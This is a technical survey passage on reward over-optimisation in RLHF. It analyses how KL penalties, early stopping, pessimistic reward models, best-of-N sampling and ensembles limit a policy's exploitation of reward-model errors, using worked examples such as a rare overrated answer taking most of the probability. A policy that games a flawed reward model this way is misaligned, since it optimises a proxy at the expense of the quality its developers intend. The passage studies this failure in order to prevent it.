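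With regularisation, a low enough test error ensures that the trained policy has less regret than π_ref, provided the data cover everything and π_ref is not already optimal for the regularised objective. But Fluri and colleagues also construct mismatches for any fixed strength of regularisation. For RLHF with a KL penalty, their construction requires each prompt to have a bad answer that π_ref gives with low enough probability.

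The 10,000-answer example shows why the penalty doesn't prevent this. At β = 0.2, a score of about 2.5 gives the bad answer half of the probability. If the answer were 100 times rarer, it would need a score of about 3.4, and the average error would be only about 0.0000034. The required score rises only with the logarithm of the answer's rarity, while the answer's weight in the test error falls in proportion to its probability.

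The penalty protects better when the scores are bounded. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) shows that if all scores for a prompt lie within a range of width w, the regularised policy multiplies any answer's probability by at most exp(w/β). The scores in the example have a range of 1.5, so at β = 0.5 the bad answer's probability can rise at most 20-fold, to 0.002. At β = 0.1 the limit is a factor of about 3 million, so the bound gives no protection.

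These are worst-case results. A data distribution counts as unsafe if even one reward model with low test error leads to high regret, however unlikely training is to produce that model. Fluri notes that deep learning often does better than the worst case, and that it is unclear how much these mismatches explain failures in practice. The gold-model experiments show that real training does produce harmful errors, though optimisation usually helps for a while before they do harm.

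### Rewards known only up to a constant

The Bradley–Terry probability depends only on the difference between two rewards. Adding any number c(x) to every answer's reward for prompt x leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so comparisons cannot determine c(x). Kang shows that adding c(x) also leaves the top answer and the KL-regularised policy unchanged.

The condition that a reward model is nowhere above the true reward is therefore meaningful only with a fixed baseline c(x) for each prompt. Any reward model with bounded errors becomes pessimistic if c(x) is low enough. In the 10,000-answer example, subtracting 2 from every score puts the good answers at −1, the ordinary ones at −1.5 and the bad one at 0. No score now exceeds the true reward, but the bad answer still has the highest score, so the policy still loses 1.

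Subtracting a constant c(x) from every score for prompt x does not change the bound E_x[δ(x,ŷ) − δ(x,y*)], because it lowers both terms equally, as a uniform cut does. It does raise the plain bound, E_x[−δ(x,y*)], which grows without limit as the scores are lowered. The constants cancel only if every policy faces the same prompts and each constant is subtracted once per prompt. If the constant is subtracted at every token, answers of different lengths lose different totals and the constants no longer cancel, as with episodes of unequal length.

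Researchers fix the baseline in several ways. Kang sets the average reward under π_ref to zero for each prompt. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) makes the rewards of all answers to a prompt sum to zero. Neither choice suits a pessimistic reward model, because if the true and learned rewards have the same average over the possible answers, the learned reward cannot be lower for one answer without being higher for another.

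One baseline that works is a fixed answer for each prompt, to which both reward functions assign zero. Pessimism then means that the reward model never overestimates how much better another answer is than the fixed one. By the middle inequality of the value-function sandwich, the planned value is a lower bound on the policy's true improvement over always giving the fixed answer.

### Are there gaps between answers?

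Kang assumes that, under every reward function the learner considers, each prompt has one answer whose reward exceeds all others by at least a fixed positive amount. The expected loss from choosing the top-scored answer then falls exponentially with the number of comparisons. To defend the assumption, Kang argues that answers are discrete sequences of tokens and that people can hardly distinguish answers whose rewards are nearly equal. With a reward gap of 0.01, people would prefer the better answer 50.25% of the time, and it would take about 40,000 comparisons of that pair to reduce the standard error to 0.25 percentage points, the difference from 50%.

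By that argument, a tiny gap may not matter to people, but tiny gaps can still be common. Changing one word of a good answer often produces another that is almost as good. If a million answers had rewards spread at random between 0 and 1, the best two would differ by about a millionth on average. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a test for reward models, includes a set of questions with several correct answers, and checks whether the model separates right answers from wrong ones more clearly than it separates the right answers from each other. Kang's simulation has only six actions, and it searches through candidate problems until it finds one with a gap of at least 0.2 in every context.

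When answers are nearly equal, it is unrealistic to expect to identify exactly the best one. But if all scores are within ε of the true rewards, the loss is at most 2ε, however many near ties there are. A large gap does not protect against a large error. In the 10,000-answer example, the gap between the good answers and the next best is 0.5, but the error on the bad answer is 2.

Luo and colleagues replace the fixed gap with a margin condition on human preferences. For most prompts, people must clearly prefer the best answer to each alternative. The fraction of prompts where this preference is within t of 50% must be at most c·t^(α/(1−α)), for a constant c and some α between 0 and 1. The loss is then at most a constant times the mean squared error of the rewards, raised to the power 1/(3 − 2α), compared with a power of 1/3 without the condition. If the squared error is summed over all answers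 to a prompt, the three-part split already gives a power of 1/2 without any margin, so the margin condition improves the power only when α exceeds 1/2. The condition also counts exact ties, so it fails if a fixed share of prompts has two equally good best answers.

### Stopping early

If true quality first rises and then falls, stopping in time avoids the fall. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) looked for this pattern in small simulated problems, including grid worlds and randomly generated MDPs, with proxy rewards at varying distances from the true reward. They found it in 19.3% of their experiments.

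Their explanation relies on the fact that a policy's value is linear in its visit frequencies. The possible visit frequencies form a convex shape with flat faces. A steepest-ascent optimiser first moves in the direction of the proxy reward, which also raises the true reward if the angle between the two rewards is below 90°. When the path reaches a face, it has to turn to follow that face, and the true reward may then fall.

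Suppose the planner knows that the angle between the two rewards is at most θ. If the next step makes an angle φ with the proxy, the true reward is certain to rise only if φ + θ < 90°, which is the same as cos φ > sin θ. Karwowski and colleagues therefore stop when

    gain in proxy value / distance moved  <  sin θ · (length of the proxy reward)

where the length leaves out anything that no policy can change, such as a constant for each prompt. Among the policies on a steepest-ascent path, this one has the best worst-case true value over all rewards of a given length within the angle θ.

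In the 10,000-answer example, the angle θ is 7.6° and the proxy's length is 15.1, so the threshold is 2.0. The first part of the path gains 15.1 per unit of distance and ends with 99.7% of the probability on good answers and 0.3% on the bad one. The next part would shift probability from the good answers to the bad one, but it would gain 1.0 per unit, which is below the threshold. The rule therefore stops before this part, and the policy earns 0.997. If the planner used an incorrect upper bound of 3° for θ, the threshold would be 0.8 and the path would continue to the bad answer.

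The rule prevented every fall in their experiments, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It stops optimisation as soon as the reward might start to fall under any permitted reward function, even if the true reward would have kept rising. Their general bound on the remaining loss can also be very loose. For true and proxy rewards of length 1, the bound is the largest distance between any two policies' visit frequencies minus cos θ times the distance travelled. In the 10,000-answer example, after scaling back to the original rewards, the bound is about 21, although no policy can lose more than 1.

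For a language model, nobody can list all the answers or readily measure this angle, so developers limit the KL divergence instead. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, study how that limit K should depend on the number of comparisons M. They assume that rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and that each answer suits a given prompt with probability p. The expected gain over the reference policy is then at most

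    σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

The M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM suit the prompt, and they provide no evidence for preferring any other answer. Raising the KL limit much above log(pM) therefore brings no further gain. Ten times as many comparisons justify raising the limit by only about 2.3.

Aouad and colleagues tested the dependence on M with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy, the highest gold score reached by best-of-n followed √(log M) closely (R² = 0.992). log M fitted almost as well (0.990), and √M fitted much worse (0.803). The theory explains why gains level off, but not why true quality falls. In the theory, the best gains come from a proxy that equals the expected true reward given the comparisons, and optimising such a proxy harder never lowers the true reward on average.

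## Pessimistic reward models: guarantees and experiments

Limiting how far a policy may move is one defence against an unreliable reward model. Another is to lower the rewards where the comparisons provide little evidence, as pessimistic value iteration does with recorded episodes. One way to do this is to subtract a penalty from the score of each answer,

    r⁻(x,y) = r̂(x,y) − Γ(x,y)

and optimise the policy against r⁻. The other is to keep a whole set of reward functions that fit the comparisons, and to score each policy by the lowest value that any function in the set gives it.

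### One proof for both forms

Write J(π) for the true expected reward of a policy and J⁻(π) for its pessimistic score, and let π⁻ be the policy with the highest score. The value-function sandwich becomes

    J⁻(π*) ≤ J⁻(π⁻) ≤ J(π⁻) ≤ J(π*)

Only the middle link depends on the form of pessimism. With penalties, it holds, as before, if r⁻ never exceeds the true reward. With a set of reward functions, it holds if the true reward belongs to the set, because then the lowest value in the set can't exceed the true value. Either way, the plain bound follows, so the loss is at most J(π*) − J⁻(π*). Since comparisons reveal only differences in reward, all these values are relative to a fixed baseline answer or policy.

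The least favourable reward function can differ from one policy to the next, so the worst-case form need not correspond to any single pessimistic reward. It can also be less severe than subtracting a penalty on each prompt. Suppose a policy's answer to each of two equally common prompts may be overrated by up to 0.4, but the comparisons rule out both answers being overrated together. Penalties would lower the policy's estimated value by 0.4, but the worst case is only 0.2 below the estimate because the error can occur on only one of the two prompts.

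### Estimates from comparisons

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, assume that the reward is linear, r(x,y) = θ·φ(x,y), where φ(x,y) is a known vector of d features. The usual estimate θ̂ makes the n recorded choices as probable as possible. For each comparison, let u be the difference between the feature vectors of the two answers, and let M be the average of uuᵀ over all comparisons. With probability at least 1 − δ,

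    √( (θ̂ − θ)ᵀ M (θ̂ − θ) ) ≤ f,   where f = C · √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) )

and C is a constant. (If M has no inverse, they add a small multiple of the identity matrix.) The values of θ that satisfy this inequality form an ellipsoid, and the lowest value of a policy over the ellipsoid is

    J⁻(π) = θ̂·(φ_π − v) − f · √( (φ_π − v)ᵀ M⁻¹ (φ_π − v) )

where φ_π is the average feature vector of the policy's answers. So for linear rewards the worst case is itself an estimate minus a penalty, although the penalty belongs to the policy as a whole. Penalising each answer separately would subtract at least as much, because an average of vectors is never longer than the vectors are on average.

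The baseline vector v cancels from the difference between two policies' true values, but it changes the penalties. If the first feature equals 1 for every answer, it cancels in every comparison, so the data contain no information about its coefficient, and the penalty would be unlimited with v = 0. Zhu and colleagues suggest setting v to the most common feature vector in the data.

The loss is at most twice the penalty of π*, by the sandwich inequality. The constant γ shrinks exponentially as the range of possible rewards grows, because when one answer wins nearly every comparison, we learn little from further comparisons about how much better it is. Zhu and colleagues also prove a lower bound that matches their upper bound up to constants for problems with the same coverage.

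They construct a case in which the usual estimate fails without a penalty. It has four answers, with true coefficients −1 and 0.1:

| Answer | Features | True reward | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | −0.9 | n − 1 with answer 2 |
| 2 | (1, 0) | −1.0 | n − 1 with answer 1, one with answer 3 |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | one with answer 2 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 0.1 | none |

With probability 0.27, the single comparison between answers 2 and 3 favours answer 2. The estimated coefficient of the first feature is then almost certainly positive when n is large, so answer 1 or 2 gets the highest score and the learner loses at least 1. Zhu and colleagues prove that the expected loss is at least 0.1 for every n above 1, and it approaches about 0.27 as the number of comparisons grows.

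With v = 0, the penalty on answer 4 is about f, which shrinks as 1/√n. The penalties on answers 1 and 2 are about f·√n, which does not shrink, because only one comparison gives information about the first feature. The pessimistic learner's loss therefore tends to zero. Answer 4 never appears in the data, but in a linear model its lead over answer 3 equals the lead of answer 1 over answer 2, which the learner estimates from n − 1 comparisons.

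Such inferences depend on the reward model being linear in its parameters. When it is nonlinear, as in a neural network whose layers are all trained, the paper's error bound contains an extra term that does not vanish as the amount of data grows.

### Adversarial rewards

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, allow any class of reward functions that contains the true one, and they replace the sharp boundary of the set with a cost for fitting the data badly. Let L(r) be the average loss of r on N comparisons, the quantity that ordinary reward modelling minimises. Each policy gets the score

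    T(π) = min_r { J_r(π) − J_r(π_base) + L(r)/η } − β · KL(π, π_ref)

where π_base is a baseline policy and η controls how much a poor fit costs. The learner chooses the policy with the highest score.

Since the true reward r* is one of the candidates, T(π) − L(r*)/η cannot exceed the true advantage of π over the baseline. The sandwich then bounds the loss of the chosen policy π̂ relative to any policy π:

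    J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ max_r { D_r(π) − [L(r) − L(r*)]/η } + β · KL(π, π_ref)

where D_r(π) is the amount by which r understates the advantage of π. Let Δ be the root mean square error of r on the reward differences in the data. If the data cover π, D_r(π) is at most C·Δ for some constant C. A wrong reward function also fits worse, by at least cΔ² minus a sampling error of s/N. The expression CΔ − cΔ²/η is largest at Δ = ηC/(2c), so

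    J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ ηC²/(4c) + s/(ηN) + β · KL(π, π_ref)

With η and β proportional to 1/√N, every term falls as 1/√N, but the constants are large. If rewards range from 0 to R, the theorem of Liu and colleagues contains the factor (1 + e^R)². For R = 5 this factor is about 22,000, and the bound exceeds the whole range of rewards unless there are many millions of comparisons.

Finding the worst reward function for every policy would be impractical for a language model. But if the class of reward functions is convex, or meets a similar condition, the learner can minimise over rewards first and optimise the policy second. The best policy for a given reward then has the KL-regularised form. Liu and colleagues use this form to write the reward in terms of the policy and train the policy directly. Their objective is the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons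 without a separate reward model, plus a term that encourages imitation of the baseline. In the experiments, the baseline consists of the preferred answers in the data.

A small example shows what the imitation term does. Three answers have true rewards of 1, 0.5 and 0, and the data contain one comparison, in which the first beats the second. The reference policy gives the answers probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, for an expected reward of 0.675. The DPO loss is smallest when the second answer has zero probability, however the rest is divided. If the first and third answers split it equally, the expected reward is only 0.5, lower than the reference policy's. Adding the imitation term to the loss puts all the probability on the first answer.

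Liu and colleagues tested the method on two series of models with about 7 billion parameters. GPT-4 picked the method's answers over DPO's 56% of the time in one series and 54% in the other. With 150 prompts in each test, the standard error is up to about 4 percentage points, so neither result is clearly different from 50%. Scores on two public benchmarks also rose slightly. The proof doesn't cover these models, since neural networks of a given design may not form a convex class and training may not find the best solution.

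### Fine-tuning a reward model to be pessimistic

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, make the reward model itself pessimistic, so that developers can optimise against it without a KL penalty. They start from an ordinary reward model. At each training step they pick an answer by best-of-n sampling and adjust the model to reduce that answer's lead over a reference answer. A second term in the objective keeps the model's predictions of the recorded comparisons accurate. The aim is to solve

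    min_r { [J_r(best-of-n for r) − J_r(π_ref)] + w · L(r) }

where w is the weight on fit. Using best-of-n sampling avoids training a new policy after each adjustment, because no reward function yields a best-of-n policy with a higher average score under r than r itself does.

By their theorem, best-of-n with the exact solution earns nearly as much as best-of-n with any other reward function in the class, provided the data cover the latter policy. The shortfall is of order 1/√N, with a similar exponential constant. The sandwich alone doesn't prove this, because it applies to a policy chosen for its own worst case, whereas this procedure chooses a reward function whose best policy scores low. Liu and colleagues prove that the two approaches are equivalent under their convexity condition and with a KL term. Xu and colleagues' theorem also needs such a condition, but they don't state one.

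To see why, suppose there are only two candidate reward functions, both of which give the reference answer 0. The true function gives answer a 0.5 and answer b 0, while the false one gives a 0.490 and b 0.491. If the data compare a with the reference but never include b, the false function fits almost as well as the true one. Its highest score is 0.009 lower, so the procedure selects it if the weighted penalty for its worse fit is less than 0.009. Best-of-n then returns b whenever b is among the draws, and loses 0.5 relative to a. Scoring each answer by the lower of its two rewards would give a 0.490 and b 0, so the learner would choose a.

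The experiments support the method better than the theory does. Xu and colleagues trained models of 1 billion parameters to summarise posts, and a larger model judged whether each summary was better than one written by a person. They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with and without a KL penalty:

| Reward model | Win rate with KL penalty | Win rate without | KL divergence without |
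|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% | 7.2% | 193 |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% | 40.8% | 114 |

Without the KL penalty, the policy collapsed when trained on the ordinary reward model but not when trained on the pessimistic one. But the pessimistic model's best result is only 0.6 points above the ordinary method with its usual KL penalty. With best-of-n sampling, the pessimistic model raised the win rate from 28.4% to 38.2% at n = 16, but only from 34.2% to 36.8% at n = 128.

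On a second task, writing positive continuations of film reviews, the new method scored 98.3% and DPO scored 95.0%. Liu and colleagues' method did worse than DPO on both tasks. The theorem doesn't apply to the PPO policies, because it compares only best-of-n policies.

### How best-of-N gets worse as N grows

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) study how best to use a given reward model. Let ε² be the model's mean squared error on answers drawn from π_ref, and let C_π be the average of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over answers drawn from π. They prove that for every method there is some problem on which it loses at least ¼·ε·√C relative to a comparison policy π with C_π ≤ C.

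For best-of-N sampling and rewards between 0 and 1, their upper bound is, up to constants and logarithms,

    loss ≤ C/N + ε·√N

More draws make a good answer more likely, which reduces the first term, but they also make a badly overrated answer more likely, which accounts for the second term. Suppose an answer has probability 1/N under π_ref, and the reward model overrates it by e but scores every other answer correctly. Then ε² = e²/N, so e = ε·√N. Best-of-N draws this answer about 63% of the time. If the error places it just above a better answer, the expected loss is about 0.63·ε·√N.

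The best choice of N is about (C/ε)^(2/3), which gives a loss of order C^(1/3)·ε^(2/3). Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N cannot achieve a better power of ε in general. Best-of-N does better when the ratio π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) is never large for the policy π it is compared with. If C∞ is the largest value of this ratio, a suitable N gives a loss of about ε·√C∞, up to logarithmic factors.

Their alternative is pessimistic in the worst-case sense. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error on the answers of any policy π is at most ε·√C_π. Write Ĵ(π) for its average score. Then

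    J⁻(π) = Ĵ(π) − ε·√C_π

is never above the true value, and the sandwich gives a loss of at most 2ε·√C_π*. To get a policy that is easy to sample from, they replace the square root by a linear penalty, using the inequality

    ε·√C_π ≤ τ·C_π/2 + ε²/(2τ)

The last term is the same for every policy, so it is a uniform cut and doesn't affect the choice. The best policy for the remaining objective is

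    π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · max{ 0, (r̂(x,y) − λ)/τ }

where λ makes the probabilities add up to 1. An answer's probability now grows only linearly with its score, instead of exponentially as with a KL penalty.

In the 10,000-answer example from the previous section, one bad answer has a score of 2 instead of 0, so ε = 0.02. The policy that chooses evenly among the 1,000 good answers has C = 10. The theoretical setting τ = ε/√C = 0.0063 gives the bad answer a probability of 1.7%, and the resulting policy earns 0.983, far more than with any KL penalty. Best-of-100 does slightly better, but best-of-10,000 does much worse. With the new method, more draws only bring the sampled distribution closer to the one given by the formula, so the guarantee doesn't get worse as N grows.

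The guarantee applies to any reward model, including the neural ones in the experiments, but it depends on ε, which is unknown without access to the true rewards. Huang and colleagues tested the method with Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, on three sets of questions with four reward models. With 8,192 draws and the weakest reward model, best-of-N lowered accuracy on school mathematics by 5.6% relative to the base model, while the pessimistic method raised it by 0.9%. The pessimistic method had the higher average in 8 of the 12 combinations, and in the other four the error ranges overlapped. The comparison favours the pessimistic method, because Huang and colleagues tuned τ but kept N fixed. They suggest that the differences are small because answers in these tests are either right or wrong, so C∞ equals C for the optimal policy and well-tuned best-of-N is close to optimal.

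### Penalties from prediction error

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, object that a penalty on the whole distribution treats all unusual answers alike, including those that the reward model scores correctly. They attach a penalty to each answer instead, in a method they call caution. A small network learns to predict the internal activations of the reward model on typical answers from the language model. On unfamiliar answers its predictions tend to be worse, and the squared error becomes the penalty:

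    r⁻(x,y) = r̂(x,y) − λ · ‖predicted activations − actual activations‖²

The name comes from curiosity methods, in which an exploring learner receives a bonus for the same kind of error.

They trained the predictor on answers to school mathematics problems only (GSM8K), then used it for best-of-N on those problems, on harder mathematics (MATH-500) and on varied reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). Each cell gives the best accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512:

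| Test | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 81.3% → 80.3% | 82.6% → 81.1% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 12.3% → 10.1% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 22.9% → 22.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

Adding the penalty reduced the decline on all three tests. On the two harder tests, choosing the most familiar answer without using the reward model worked even better. The benefit on those two tests came from rejecting unusual answers, and the reward model's scores made the choice worse.

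Larger predictors reproduced the activations more accurately but gave lower accuracy at large N. Yu and colleagues attribute this to larger predictors also being good at predicting unfamiliar answers. Predicting the outputs of a random network, as some curiosity methods do, helped much less. It reached at most 74.9% at N = 512, compared with 81.0% for caution in the same test.

Their examples suggest that the penalty partly detects format. One wrong answer that ignored the required format fell from first place out of 1,000 to 996th, and a correct answer in the right format rose from 976th to first. An answer wrong in a familiar way would escape the penalty. Yu and colleagues prove an advantage over best-of-N only in a simplified linear setting, so the evidence for caution with neural networks is experimental.

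### An effective reward under uncertainty

Many penalties have a strength that developers must tune. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive one from the KL temperature β. They replace the single score of an answer by a probability distribution p over its possible rewards. The worst case may use any other distribution Q, at a cost of β times its KL divergence from p:

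    r̃ = min_Q { E_Q[r] + β·KL(Q, p) } = −β · log E_p[ exp(−r/β) ]

This gives each answer an effective reward r̃, which replaces the score in the usual objective. As β grows, r̃ approaches the mean of p, and as β approaches zero it approaches the lowest possible reward.

If p is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², then E_p[exp(−r/β)] = exp(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)). Taking the logarithm and multiplying by −β gives

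    r̃ = μ − σ²/(2β)

For example, suppose one answer has μ = 1 and σ = 0.2, and a less certain one has μ = 2 and σ = 1. Their effective rewards are 0.98 and 1.5 at β = 1, and 0.9 and −0.5 at β = 0.2. The penalty grows automatically as the KL constraint on the policy weakens.

This can strongly affect over-optimisation. In the 10,000-answer example, if the bad answer has σ = 1 and the other scores are treated as certain, the policy gives the bad answer exp(1/β − 1/(2β²)) times the probability of any one good answer. This ratio is at most 1.65 for any β, so the bad answer's probability stays below 0.2%. With σ = 0.2, the ratio can reach about 270,000, and at β = 0.04 the policy gives the bad answer more than 99% of the probability. The reward model's error on this answer is 2, ten times that σ. The formula therefore protects the policy only if the stated uncertainty is realistic.

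### Is the penalised reward below the true one?

The middle step of the sandwich argument requires a lower bound on the true value of the chosen policy. Hahami and colleagues prove only the weaker result that r̃ is never above the mean of p. Even if the true reward follows the normal distribution p, it is above r̃ with probability Φ(σ/(2β)), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. At β = 0.5, this probability is 84% for σ = 1 but only 58% for σ = 0.2. The penalised reward is therefore too high most often for well-measured answers, those with small σ.

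The excess is limited if the errors are in proportion to σ. Suppose that no score is wrong by more than z·σ. Then

    r̃ − r ≤ zσ − σ²/(2β) ≤ βz²/2

for every answer. Subtracting βz²/2 from all effective rewards would make them truly pessimistic, and being a uniform cut, it wouldn't change which answer looks best. The sandwich then bounds the loss from choosing the answer with the highest r̃ by

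    zσ* + σ*²/(2β) + βz²/2

where σ* is the uncertainty of the best answer. The bound is smallest at β = σ*/z, where it equals 2zσ*, the same as for a penalty of zσ.

No such limit is available for caution. Yu and colleagues intend the lowered score to be below the true reward, but their penalty measures how unfamiliar an answer is and isn't guaranteed to exceed the reward model's error. They also standardise the scores and penalties, so the lowered scores aren't on the same scale as the true rewards.

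### Ensembles and shared errors

A common way to estimate σ is to train several reward models and measure how far their scores differ. Developers then use the average score, the lowest score, or the average minus a multiple of the variance. Hahami and colleagues show that r̃ approaches the average for large β and the lowest score for small β, and that the third rule is the normal approximation of r̃. They cite experiments in which taking the lowest score or subtracting a multiple of the variance reduced over-optimisation, although taking the lowest score sometimes did worse than averaging when the ensemble was small or its members were too similar.

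The normal approximation can be far too pessimistic when the models disagree sharply. Suppose eight of ten models give an answer a score of 2 and the other two give it 0. At β = 0.1, the exact effective reward is 0.16. The average is 1.6 and the estimated variance is 0.71, so the approximation gives 1.6 − 3.56 = −1.96, far below any model's score. The variance is also hard to estimate from few models, with a relative error of about 71% when there are five.

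The problem is more serious when all the members make the same mistake. If every model gives the bad answer a score of 2, the average and the minimum are both 2 and the variance is zero, so every rule leaves the score unchanged. This can realistically happen because members often share training data and a pretrained network, and the experiments that Hahami and colleagues cite found such shared failures.

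Adding members to the ensemble doesn't solve this. If each model's error is the sum of a shared part with standard deviation 0.8 and an independent part with standard deviation 0.6, the spread of the scores reflects only the independent part. Averaging five members reduces the error's standard deviation from 1.0 to 0.84, and averaging more cannot reduce it below 0.8.

### Too much pessimism

Larger penalties make it more likely that the effective rewards are below the true rewards everywhere, but they also increase the deficit on the best answer. Suppose an unusual answer has a true reward of 1.5 and the reward model scores it correctly, with σ = 0.8. A familiar answer has a reward of 1.0 and σ = 0.1. At β = 0.2 their effective rewards are −0.1 and 0.975, so the policy favours the familiar answer and loses 0.5 in true reward. This loss is within the sandwich bound, because the deficit on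 the best answer is 1.6.

Combining a pessimistic reward model with a KL penalty, a second kind of pessimism, can also be harmful. With the pessimistic reward model of Xu and colleagues, the policy trained without the penalty did better than the one trained with it. The better policy's KL divergence from π_ref was ten times as large, so a limit on that divergence would have excluded it.

A penalty cannot distinguish a good answer from a bad one if the data contain no evidence about either. In the three-answer example of Liu and colleagues, the third answer never appears in the comparison. If its true reward were 2 instead of 0, the pessimistic method would make the same choice from the same data, with a loss of 1.

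### What a gap would add

None of the bounds above assumes a gap between the best answer and the next best. The results of Kang and of Luo and colleagues in the previous section do assume a margin, but for reward models without a penalty. The earlier arguments about gaps still apply to some pessimistic methods.

In the four-answer case of Zhu and colleagues, the smallest gap is 0.1, between answers 4 and 3, so any wrong choice loses at least 0.1. Once enough comparisons bring the bound on the loss below 0.1, the pessimistic learner therefore chooses answer 4 and loses nothing, with probability at least 1 − δ. The gap doesn't help the usual estimate, whose error on the first feature doesn't shrink.

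With many prompts, a gap of g limits the share of wrong answers to the average loss divided by g, just as it limited the number of mistakes per episode. A gap can also improve the rate if each answer has its own penalty and the penalty always covers the error. The deficits are then at most 2Γ, and the bound in squared deficits for a one-step problem gives

    loss ≤ 4 · E[ Γ(x,y*)² ] / g

where y* is the best answer to prompt x. If the penalties shrink as 1/√n, this bound falls as 1/n. Caution and ensembles don't qualify without evidence that their penalties are large enough.

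A gap in the scores has a different effect in the sampling method of Huang and colleagues, which gives zero probability to any answer whose score is below λ. In the 10,000-answer example, the good answers score 0.5 above the ordinary ones and make up a tenth of π_ref, so the ordinary answers get zero probability once τ is at most about 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. At that setting, the good answers have 99.7% of the probability, and the bad answer has the other 0.3% because it scores higher than the good ones.
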